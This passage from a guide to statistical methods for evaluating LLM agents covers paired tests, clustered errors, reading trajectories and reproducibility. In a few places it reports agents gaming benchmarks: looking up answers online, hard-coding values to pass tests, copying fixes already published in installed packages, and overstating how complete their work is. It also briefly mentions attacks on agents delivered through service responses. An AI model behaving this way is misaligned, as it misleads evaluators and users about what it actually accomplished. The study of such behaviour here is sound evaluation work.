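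p = 2 · [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 18)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.29

Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, 29% of the time. A smaller experiment can give a clearer answer if the problems that only one system solves mostly favor the same system. In an illustration from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) with 20 problems, a new method solves eight that the old method failed and fails one that the old method solved, which gives p = 0.04.

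The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, where b and c are the two discordant counts and N is the number of tasks. Here it is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.5 to +10.5 points. The interval includes both zero and 10 points, twice the 5-point gain needed to justify the team's cost, so the result is not evidence that the two systems are equally good.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of errors in multi-agent pipelines, reports a very similar result. Two of the models it compared differed by 3.2 points on 346 items, with the discordant items split 50 to 39 (p = 0.289).

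The researcher should decide in advance whether to use the exact version of McNemar's test or an approximation. For the example study, the exact test gives p = 0.29 and a common approximation gives 0.23, so the conclusion is the same. But Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a leaderboard gap of 0.46 points between two models for which the approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The exact test is safer when there are few discordant tasks, but it is slightly more cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, it detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the approximation.

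### Ten runs per task

With ten runs, the researcher averages each system's results on each bug, then subtracts one average from the other. This gives 200 differences, dᵢ, whose mean is 4.0 points. The standard error of that mean is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √200. It is 1.4 points under the variances assumed in planning the study, so the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points. A *paired t-test* divides the mean by its standard error, which gives 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005.

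Pairing the runs and applying McNemar's test to the 2,000 pairs would treat repeated runs on the same bug as separate bugs and make the interval too narrow, at 1.9 to 6.1 points.

The result is good evidence that the team repairs more bugs like these than one agent does in a single attempt. It doesn't settle whether the team is worth its price, because the interval includes values on both sides of the 5-point threshold. The team costs $4 more per run, so each additional repair could cost from about $60 to $330, and a repair is worth $80. Readers couldn't see this uncertainty from "p = 0.005" alone.

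More runs do not remove grading errors that favour one system. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against applying significance tests to uncorrected scores from model judges, even when the judges agree well with people. For several numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Why the analysis should be paired

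Pairing removes the difficulty that the two systems share, and the gain depends on r, the correlation between their scores across tasks. Miller gives the relation

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

With ten runs, the standard errors are 2.7 points for the single agent and 2.6 for the team. Their scores have a correlation of 0.86 in the example, so pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 3.8 points to 1.4. The gain is usually smaller in practice but still large. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired analysis typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

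Two systems can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, although readers often compare systems by checking for overlap. In the example, the single agent's interval (54.6% to 65.4%) overlaps widely with the team's (58.8% to 69.2%), yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. This happens because the separate intervals include variation in difficulty that the subtraction removes. *Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. That rule is safe but can miss real differences in paired data. Here it would require a gap of 10.6 points, while the paired test needs 2.8. Miller recommends reporting each difference with its own standard error, interval and correlation, so that readers don't have to guess from the separate scores.

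Pairing is valid only if both systems received the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a planned experiment in which one system got the original repository and the other got a transformed version under the same task name, so the author treated the pairing as invalid.

### Resampling and clustered errors

The *bootstrap* gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. A program draws 200 bugs at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the study, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 runs of each bug together and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between their knowledge and a supplied text, used 5,000 resamples.

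The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the formula for a difference in success rates, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages on large benchmarks. It is more useful for ratios such as cost per success, where both the numerator and the denominator vary.

Both methods assume that the tasks are independent, but bugs from one repository may share a coding style or a test framework that suits one of the systems. Social scientists deal with such groups by using *clustered standard errors*, which Miller (2024) brought into language-model evaluation. For the difference between two systems, the formula is

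SE = (1/N) · √( Σ_g [ Σ_{i in g} (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

where g runs over the repositories and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum adds up how far each bug in a repository lies from the average. If these deviations cancel out, the repository adds little to the standard error. If they all point the same way, the sum is large and squaring makes it count heavily.

In the planning example with 20 repositories and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.7 points. Having only 20 repositories also raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.09. The interval becomes 0.4 to 7.6 points, which still narrowly excludes zero.

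Even a tiny correlation within groups of questions matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and a correlation of just 0.036 within subjects raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

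Clustered methods fail when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and calculated intervals for agents' scores by resampling whole repositories. With tasks from eight repositories, a nominal 95% interval contained the agent's score on the full benchmark 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

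Qiu's remedy takes that information from other agents' published results. If ρ is the correlation within repositories and each repository supplies V tasks, the researcher multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). For two repositories with 20 tasks each and Qiu's estimate of 0.037 for ρ, the factor is 1.31. This correction restored coverage to 94–95%. It was for one system's score, and a difference between two systems needs its own estimate of ρ.

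### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In simulated benchmarks with 100 questions and known success rates, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

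The worst cases are extreme scores. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, its estimated standard error is zero, and the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single success rate. The *Wilson interval*, for an observed rate p̂ on n tasks and z = 1.96, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the true rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the middle 95% of that distribution also begins at 84%. For two systems tested on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation between the systems' results.

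The simulations drew true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so many were near the extremes, where the usual interval is least reliable. The problem is much smaller for a rate near 60%. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but finds that the paired Bayesian method gets worse above about 125. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, all five versions of the paired test he tried, including the bootstrap, kept the false-positive rate within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. The example study's 200 bugs fall between these sample sizes. The usual interval is defensible there, and comparing it with a bootstrap interval is an easy check.

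The handbook has only five tasks, so the correct significance threshold for their paired differences is 2.776 standard errors rather than 1.96. The average lead of 0.0035 was 2.41 standard errors from zero, so it was not significant, although it would have passed the 1.96 threshold.

### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* can handle runs within tasks and tasks within repositories in a single analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a framework of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested structures and high costs. For the example study, a suitable model of the probability p that a run on bug i from repository g succeeds is

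log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u_g + t_i + (β + v_g + w_i) · x

where x is 1 for the team and 0 for the single agent. The terms u_g and t_i describe how easy the repository and the bug are, and v_g and w_i describe how much more or less than usual the team helps there. β is the team's typical effect. The model estimates how widely each kind of term varies and pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the average. A repository with three bugs therefore can't appear wildly different because of one lucky run.

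This assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale and that the variation between bugs and between repositories roughly follows bell curves. It also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the model has accounted for the bug and the system. If the researcher has a reason to expect particular repositories to differ from the rest, the model must include it. A Bayesian version also needs prior distributions, which have more influence when there are few repositories.

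In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a hierarchical Bayesian model's intervals had the right coverage at every benchmark size. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model, which favoured it. It is sensible to report the simpler paired interval too, and to investigate if the two disagree. The write-up should also give the result in percentage points, because a β of 0.2 in log-odds means little to someone deciding whether to pay for the team.

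### How claims become inflated

A researcher can calculate everything correctly and still report a false gain by choosing which results to analyse after seeing them. The simplest case is picking the best run. In the example study, the score of one full pass has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the best of ten passes will be about 3.4 points above the average. Comparing the team's best pass with the single agent's average would inflate the 4-point gap to more than 7 points.

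*Trying many configurations* has the same effect unless the researcher tests the winner again on new tasks. *Stopping when the result looks good* also selects for luck, so planned checks need stricter thresholds. A public leaderboard has no planned last check, because new models keep arriving. It can use tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results, but these need more data. Kotawala calculated that on MMLU-Pro such a test needs 2.15 times as many questions as an ordinary one.

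*Many benchmarks or metrics* create more chances for a false positive. If nothing differs and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23% with five tests and 64% with twenty. *Holm's method* keeps this chance at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of m with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the example study tests five outcomes:

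| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.005 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Success on difficult bugs | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Patches that break other features | 0.030 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No |
| Tidiness of the code | 0.041 | – | No |
| Time per repair | 0.200 | – | No |

Without the correction, the researcher would have reported four differences instead of two.

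Some researchers consider such corrections too strict for exploratory work. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Four of its 23 comparisons had p below 0.05 before correction, but even under this less strict method, one was borderline and the other three were not significant. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, reports more than a dozen uncorrected tests but recommends treating only those with p below 0.001 as confirmed.

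It is often better to name one primary comparison in advance. *FutureBench* does this and labels all its other tests exploratory. The primary test then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and readers know not to rely on the others. For the example study's claim about teamwork, the primary comparison should be between the team and the single agent at the same token budget.

### Putting uncertainty on a ranking

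In that comparison, the single agent solved 66% of the bugs with three attempts and a selector, the team solved 64%, and the single agent with one attempt solved 60%. If the three-attempt arm also had ten runs per bug, and every paired difference had a standard error of 1.4 points, both that arm and the team would clearly beat the single attempt. The team would trail the three-attempt arm by 2.0 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +0.8, so the order of those two would be uncertain.

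These pairwise results give each system a range of possible ranks. Its best rank is one plus the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse than it. The three-attempt arm and the team could each rank first or second, and the single attempt ranks third. Running three pairwise tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons, but the same differences remain significant under Holm's method.

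The bootstrap can also show how stable a ranking is. The program draws a resample of the bugs, ranks all the systems on it, and repeats this many times. The three-attempt arm would rank first in about 92% of resamples and the team in the other 8%. Resampling the bugs separately for each system would lose the benefit of pairing and make the ranking look less certain than it is.

Even on a large benchmark, many neighbouring systems on a long leaderboard can be too close to rank with confidence. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. A gap can therefore be statistically significant but still unresolved. Among the top ten systems on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved, rising to six after allowing for subjects. On an older leaderboard, every gap of up to 2 points was unresolved and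 every gap above 5 points was resolved. Because of such gaps, Arawjo's software groups tied systems into bands instead of giving each its own rank.

### What the guidelines require

Baltes and colleagues say that researchers comparing models or tools "must" use appropriate inferential statistics, not just differences in averages. They suggest the Mann–Whitney U test, the bootstrap or, for pass/fail outcomes, McNemar's test, together with effect sizes. For success rates, the difference in percentage points is an effect size. The Mann–Whitney test is for independent samples, so it doesn't suit two systems tested on the same tasks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is its paired counterpart.

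Researchers "should" repeat the experiment, describe the spread of the results and justify the number of repetitions, but they are not required to. A comparison with one run per task and p = 0.29 could therefore satisfy the "must" if it reports the 4-point difference and does not claim that the team is better. The recommendation to repeat runs is still needed, because in the survey behind HOW2BENCH, which Baltes and colleagues cite, 64.0% of 572 code benchmarks reported results from a single pass without controlling for randomness.

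## Reading the records of what the agents did

The example study now has a 4-point gap with an interval around it, but these numbers don't show how the team solved its extra bugs. Each of the 4,000 runs left a trajectory, and reading some of them can change how we interpret the gap. An agent may have passed a task in a way that the study's claim rules out, or failed because of a problem with the task or the machine. Reading may also reveal a mistake that recurs across many runs, which a developer could then fix.

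Trajectories can also explain why a score did not change. When Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to check their answers, scores hardly moved. The trajectories showed that the instruction had little effect on how the agents checked their work, so the scores don't show that checking is useless. A dedicated checking tool, by contrast, changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

### The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

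The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* of October 2025 published the logs of 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 to produce. The runs cover nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The leaderboard's cost and grading records later turned out to contain errors.

Its best-known finding concerns reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The team ran four models at a lower and a higher setting. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Most combinations also had only one full pass, so many of the small differences could be noise. Still, the result shows that extra reasoning did not reliably help these models.

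The team then used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches trajectories for behaviour described in a rubric. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the team found eight cases where agents had located the benchmark's answers, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in an online paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. In τ-bench, the worked examples supplied with the official agent came from the test set, which the team discovered only after spending about $1,000 on runs it had to discard. The logs also contained failures with very different consequences, although an agent that buys a flight with the wrong credit card can get the same score of zero as one that declines to act.

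Docent's counts for failed and successful runs show why researchers need to read both:

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Error when calling a tool | 97.7% | 100% |
| AssistantBench | Violated an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| CORE-Bench | Violated an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| AssistantBench | Blocked by the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |

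Every successful SciCode run also had tool errors, so finding them in a failed run doesn't show that they caused the failure. Someone who read only the failures could miss this. In the last row, the rubric flags a crashed browser only if the run ended without a final answer, so successful runs could hardly qualify. The fact that crashes appear almost only in failures is therefore weak evidence that they cause failure.

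### A procedure for reading trajectories

For the example study, the researcher could draw 100 passes and 100 failures at random from each system, 400 runs in all. Many studies read only failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its categories from 3,211 failed trajectories and acknowledges that this misses problems in correct ones. Because the sample contains equal numbers of passes and failures, the researcher has to weight the two groups to estimate how common a behaviour is overall. For the single agent, the weights are 0.6 for passes and 0.4 for failures.

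The people reading the records should not know which system produced a run or whether it passed, since readers who know that a run failed will look for a mistake and usually find one. The system is hard to hide because the team's records contain messages between roles. A colleague can remove the role names and merge everything into one list of actions and results, but some readers will still guess which system produced the run.

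Two readers then go through about 40 runs, note in plain words what happened, and group the notes into categories. Each category needs a definition, a rule for borderline cases and an example. For a comparison, the categories should apply to both systems. When comparing a single agent with a team, for example, "ignored evidence that the patch was wrong" is a better category than "ignored the reviewer", which can only happen in a team.

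Next, both readers label new runs independently, and the researcher calculates Cohen's kappa for each category before the readers discuss their disagreements. If the discussion changes a definition, they need to measure agreement again on fresh runs. Kappa is unstable for rare categories, so the researcher should also report the raw counts.

Having a language model label the remaining runs makes sense only after this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organization Transluce did it for 8,600 real coding sessions. Staff first read sessions by hand and chose two behaviours to measure, including overstating how complete the work was. The model Claude Fable drafted a rubric from their description and annotated examples, and they revised it. The rubric includes a step-by-step decision rule and lets the judge model mark a case as a tough call.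 In the public part of the data, the judge found severe overstatement in 1.8% of sessions. Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The example study doesn't have this problem, since both systems attempted the same bugs.

People should check a sample of the model's labels, including runs it did not flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked 31 to 49 flagged runs for each of three rubrics and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. It did not measure how many cases the model missed, so more than eight runs may have used looked-up answers.

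### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known set of categories for failures in teams of agents. Six experts analysed 150 trajectories using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of starting with a theory. To settle the definitions, three annotators went through three rounds of independently labelling five new trajectories and then resolving their disagreements. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

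MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found in 1,642 trajectories:

- *System design*: for example, repeating steps (15.7%) or disobeying the task's specification (11.8%)
- *Misalignment between agents*: for example, acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) or drifting from the task (7.4%)
- *Verification*: checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), or stopping too early (6.2%)

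A labelling program based on OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from people who had developed the definitions together, and others may agree less. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds used four categories derived from MAST and reached 0.62 for a failure's main category. They agreed more on where the failure occurred, with all three choosing the same point in 74% of cases. MAST also leaves out many failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures reported on GitHub and found that 63% were of types that MAST doesn't include, although MAST made finer distinctions among coordination failures.

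MAST's categories mostly describe symptoms. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost part of its history, because a tool returned nothing, or because it was prompted to keep trying. All three get the same label but need different repairs. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar behaviour can have different root causes. They also changed the design of existing systems, with improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. Those experiments are evidence that the new designs worked better, but they don't establish what caused any particular failure.

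### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers try to locate the mistake that made a run fail. They usually define this *decisive step* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Step accuracy* is how often a method identifies that step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it identifies the agent responsible. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve, because a method can pick the wrong step but still pick the right agent.

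*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the problem with a benchmark called Who&When, on which its reported step accuracies were 25.5% and 8.8% for the two parts. Results from 2026 are better but vary with the data:

- In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model that simply read the logs of the hand-crafted part of Who&When named the right agent in 53% of cases and the right step in 19%. On the automatically generated part, it scored 42% and 29%.
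- On the text tasks of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, a baseline that reads one step at a time named the right agent in 66% to 75% of cases and the right step in 66% to 72%, depending on the model, according to *DeFA* (2026). It identified the type of error in only 24% to 28%. *DeFA*'s own method raised this to between 34% and 41%.

Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures. To create each one, its builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives a causal basis for labelling the inserted error as the source of the failure, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

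A method can also score high accuracy because the labels tend to fall at the same position in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on τ-bench failures. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, and by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. Replay confirmed that a step had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

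Many failed bug repairs probably have no single decisive step. If an agent never opens the faulty file, for example, no one action ruined the run, and asking which step was decisive will produce an arbitrary answer.

### Testing an explanation by changing one step

A reader who knows how a run ended can nearly always come up with a convincing explanation. On CORE-Bench, runs in which the agent corrected a mistake in its search for files succeeded 28.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for other runs. Self-correction may help, but the same pattern would appear if mistakes were easier to recover from on some tasks than on others. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper says its log analysis can't determine whether removing an error would have led to success or to another error.

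A category can also be common in the results because it is common in the benchmark. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from outside services delivered 84.9% of these attacks, but they were also the delivery method in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp adjusted for other differences between tasks, the data could not show whether service responses were more or less dangerous than other delivery methods.

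Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs an experiment. The researcher restores the run to the moment before the suspected mistake, changes only that step and lets the same agent continue. *ReplayRCA*, by Canale and Soulis (2026), turns this into a score for models that diagnose failures:

effect = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

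Each rate comes from five continuations. The second term is a placebo, needed because a restarted agent may succeed anyway. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing the action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Some methods have no such control. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If three replacements had no effect and each continuation had an independent 27.7% chance of success, the step would still be counted as responsible 62% of the time.

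In one of their examples, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because an e-mail was missing or incomplete. Seven of 13 models proposed a different e-mail at step 43 that worked in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original action, an effect of +80 points. Another model attributed the failure to the refund at step 42 and proposed a larger amount. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund, an effect of −60 points, even though the diagnosis might have sounded reasonable.

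Across 62 failures, the best model's corrections had an average effect of +51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the other models most often but came only eighth by actual repairs, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. A successful repair doesn't prove that the changed step was the original cause of the failure, since a good late action can make up for an early mistake.

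The restored state has to match the original, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another but diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Researchers should compare a restored run with the original as well as with other copies. Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model, in which case they have to compare success rates over repeated continuations.

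What the researcher restores also matters. Suppose the planner in the example study blames the wrong file and the coder edits it. Correcting the plan in the coder's history while leaving the bad edit in the repository creates a situation that would never arise naturally. To measure the full effect of the plan, the researcher has to restore both the history and the repository to their state before the planner wrote it.

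### What the counts change in the example study

Suppose that in 20 of the team's 100 sampled failures, the coder ignored a correct objection from the reviewer (all numbers here are invented). The team fails 36% of its runs, so fixing this problem could add at most 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points to its success rate. Its lead over the single agent could then grow from 4 points to as much as 11.2, above the 5 points needed to justify its cost.

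The researcher tests this by restoring each of the 20 runs and making the coder act on the objection. The continuations succeed 35% of the time, compared with 25% for the placebo. The estimated gain is 7.2 × 0.10, or about 0.7 points. The lead of 4.7 points is still too small. The real gain may be smaller than estimated, because a prompt that makes the coder obey the reviewer would also affect runs that now pass, where ignoring the reviewer may have been right.

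The passes could change the conclusion more. On some tasks, the installed packages include a later release of the same project, in which the bug is already fixed. The single agent copied that fix in 3 of its 100 sampled passes, and the team copied it in 9 of its 100. If those passes don't count, the single agent's success rate falls to 60 × 0.97 = 58.2% and the team's to 64 × 0.91 = 58.2%, so the team's lead disappears.

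With samples this small, the correction has a margin of error of about 4 points, as large as the lead itself. But once the readers have found the shortcut, a program can search all 2,480 passes for commands that opened those files. Counting every such pass as a failure would be too harsh, because the agents might have solved some of the bugs anyway. It is better to delete the later releases and rerun both systems ten times on every affected bug. Rerunning only the suspicious passes would bias the result, since some would fail the second time by chance. If the team's lead disappears in the reruns, the original gap came from finding published repairs, and the study has no evidence that teamwork makes agents better at writing repairs.

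## Reporting the study so that others can repeat it

A reader may doubt the example study because its tests look weak or because another laboratory got a different result. Resolving that doubt depends on what the researcher published and whether the model still exists.

### Reanalysis, reruns and replication

A *reanalysis* applies the same or a new calculation to saved records. Liu found the errors in two public leaderboards this way, without running an agent. A *rerun* repeats the experiment with the original code, tasks and configurations. A *replication* tests the same claim with new materials, such as other bugs and a newly written team of agents. The ACM uses "reproducibility" when another group gets the same result with the original materials, and "replicability" when that group gets it with materials it developed itself. Other researchers swap the two words, so authors should describe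 what they repeated.

Commercial models make experiments hard to repeat. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a simple mathematical task fell from 84% to 51% within three months. If a model changes but keeps its name, a rerun tests a different system, so a different score does not refute the original one. OpenAI supplies a fingerprint that can reveal such a change, but researchers cannot use it to run the earlier version. A rerun becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model.

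Once a provider withdraws or changes a closed model, others can no longer rerun the original experiment, but they can reanalyze its records for as long as those survive. They can also repeat the experiment with another model, which can show whether teamwork helps more widely but not whether the original numbers were right. An open model avoids most of this problem because others can use a checksum to confirm that they have loaded the same weights, although results will still vary between runs.

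### How often reruns succeed

The best measurement of the reproducibility of LLM studies in software engineering comes from *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), the check of 85 conference papers that Baltes and colleagues cite. Of the 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to be of use. The team tried to reproduce 18 studies and could run only five. Two of those five reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce.

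The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published values fell inside the middle 95% of the new ones. This test is strict for a study with many results, because one or two of 32 values would fall outside by chance even if nothing had changed. But some gaps were far too large to be explained by chance. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, while the reruns gave 46% to 55%. The paper had not stated which version of GPT-4 it used, so nobody can tell whether the model or something else caused the difference.

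Most of the obstacles that Angermeir and colleagues met when trying to reproduce such studies were ordinary ones. Among the 18 packages, six lacked files, six had problems with software versions and five contained faulty code. Withdrawn models, which affected five packages, were the only obstacle specific to commercial LLMs. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) instead attributes the difficulty to closed models, unstable interfaces and non-standard prompts. The ACM's "reusable" badge was little help, since about half of the papers that had it no longer met its requirements a year later.

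The five studies that ran were mostly tests of single calls to a model. Studies of agents have more components that could be missing, so their rate is unlikely to be better.

Agents now try to reproduce research papers. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of the machine-learning papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of the papers without weights, and 12% of the papers without code. These rates depend partly on the agent's skill, and each group contains different papers, but they suggest that releasing code makes a paper much easier to reproduce.

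### What the guidelines require for agents

The guidelines of Baltes and colleagues specify where each piece of information belongs as well as whether it is a "must" or a "should". For agents, the main items are:

| Information | Duty | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, experiment dates, chosen parameters | must | paper |
| Default parameters, checksums or fingerprints | should | either |
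| Architecture of the harness and the model's part in it | must | paper, details in supplement |
| Source code of the harness, where legally possible | should | either |
| Hosting and infrastructure | must | either |
| All prompts and prompt templates | must | supplement |
| How the prompts were developed | should | paper |
| Kinds of context file in use | must | paper |
| Full text of the context files | should | supplement |
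| Summary of the available tools | must | paper |
| Complete tool descriptions | should | supplement |
| Agent roles, reasoning method and message flow | must | paper, details in supplement |
| Trajectories, including any plans | should | supplement |

A *context file*, often named AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions for a project, and the harness adds it to the model's input on every call. It can affect an agent's behavior as much as a prompt does. The wording of tool descriptions, and even their order, can also influence which tool the model picks.

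Reporting trajectories is only a "should" for most studies, but they make it possible to reanalyze a study after its model is withdrawn. The model's exact version number is of very little use by then. Researchers who use a commercial model would do well to treat reporting trajectories as a "must".

Papers on agents often omit even simple details. Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 papers on agents from leading conferences. All named their models, but only three gave exact versions.

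### A methods paragraph for the example study

The paragraph below covers the single agent, the team and the single agent with three attempts. All its names, dates and numbers are invented.

> The experiment ran from 5 to 16 October 2026 and compared three systems on 200 bug reports from 20 open-source Python projects. Each system ran ten times on each bug (6,000 runs in total). All systems used the model Larch 2 (version larch-2-2026-08-14) at temperature 0.7, with at most 16,000 output tokens per call, through its developer's interface, which does not accept a random seed. The harness, Trellis 1.4.2, provided a shell, a file editor and a submit command, and loaded the AGENTS.md files that six projects contain. The single agent made one attempt. The three-attempt system made three independent attempts, then used one more model call to choose among the patches. In the team, a planner read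 the bug report and sent a plan to a coder, which sent its patch to a reviewer. The reviewer could return the patch with comments up to twice. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the researcher revised each system's prompts three times on 40 other bugs. Runs had no network access and stopped after two hours or 4 million tokens. A run succeeded if its final patch passed all hidden tests (grader version 1.3). Runs that timed out stayed in the results, and the pipeline repeated the 54 runs that ended because of infrastructure failures. The single agent used on average 380,000 input and 20,000 output tokens per run ($2.00 at October prices), and each of the other systems used three times as many ($6.00). The supplement contains all prompts, tool descriptions, context files, container image identifiers, code and trajectories.

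The supplement should also let a reader match each result to its settings. The package for *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares single agents with teams of two and four, has configuration files that record each run's model, prompt strategy, agent design, task, hardware and repetition number.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

The audit that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi published in May 2026 began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. An afternoon of reading both reports and the benchmark's code did not reveal whether the scores were comparable. The audit therefore asked how much benchmark papers disclose about their own evaluations. It covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, which consist of fixed questions or short programming problems. Each paper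 received 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields:

| Field | Examples of what it covers | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, subset, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | model, sampling, date, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
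| Failures | number in each category | 0.31 | 0.62 |
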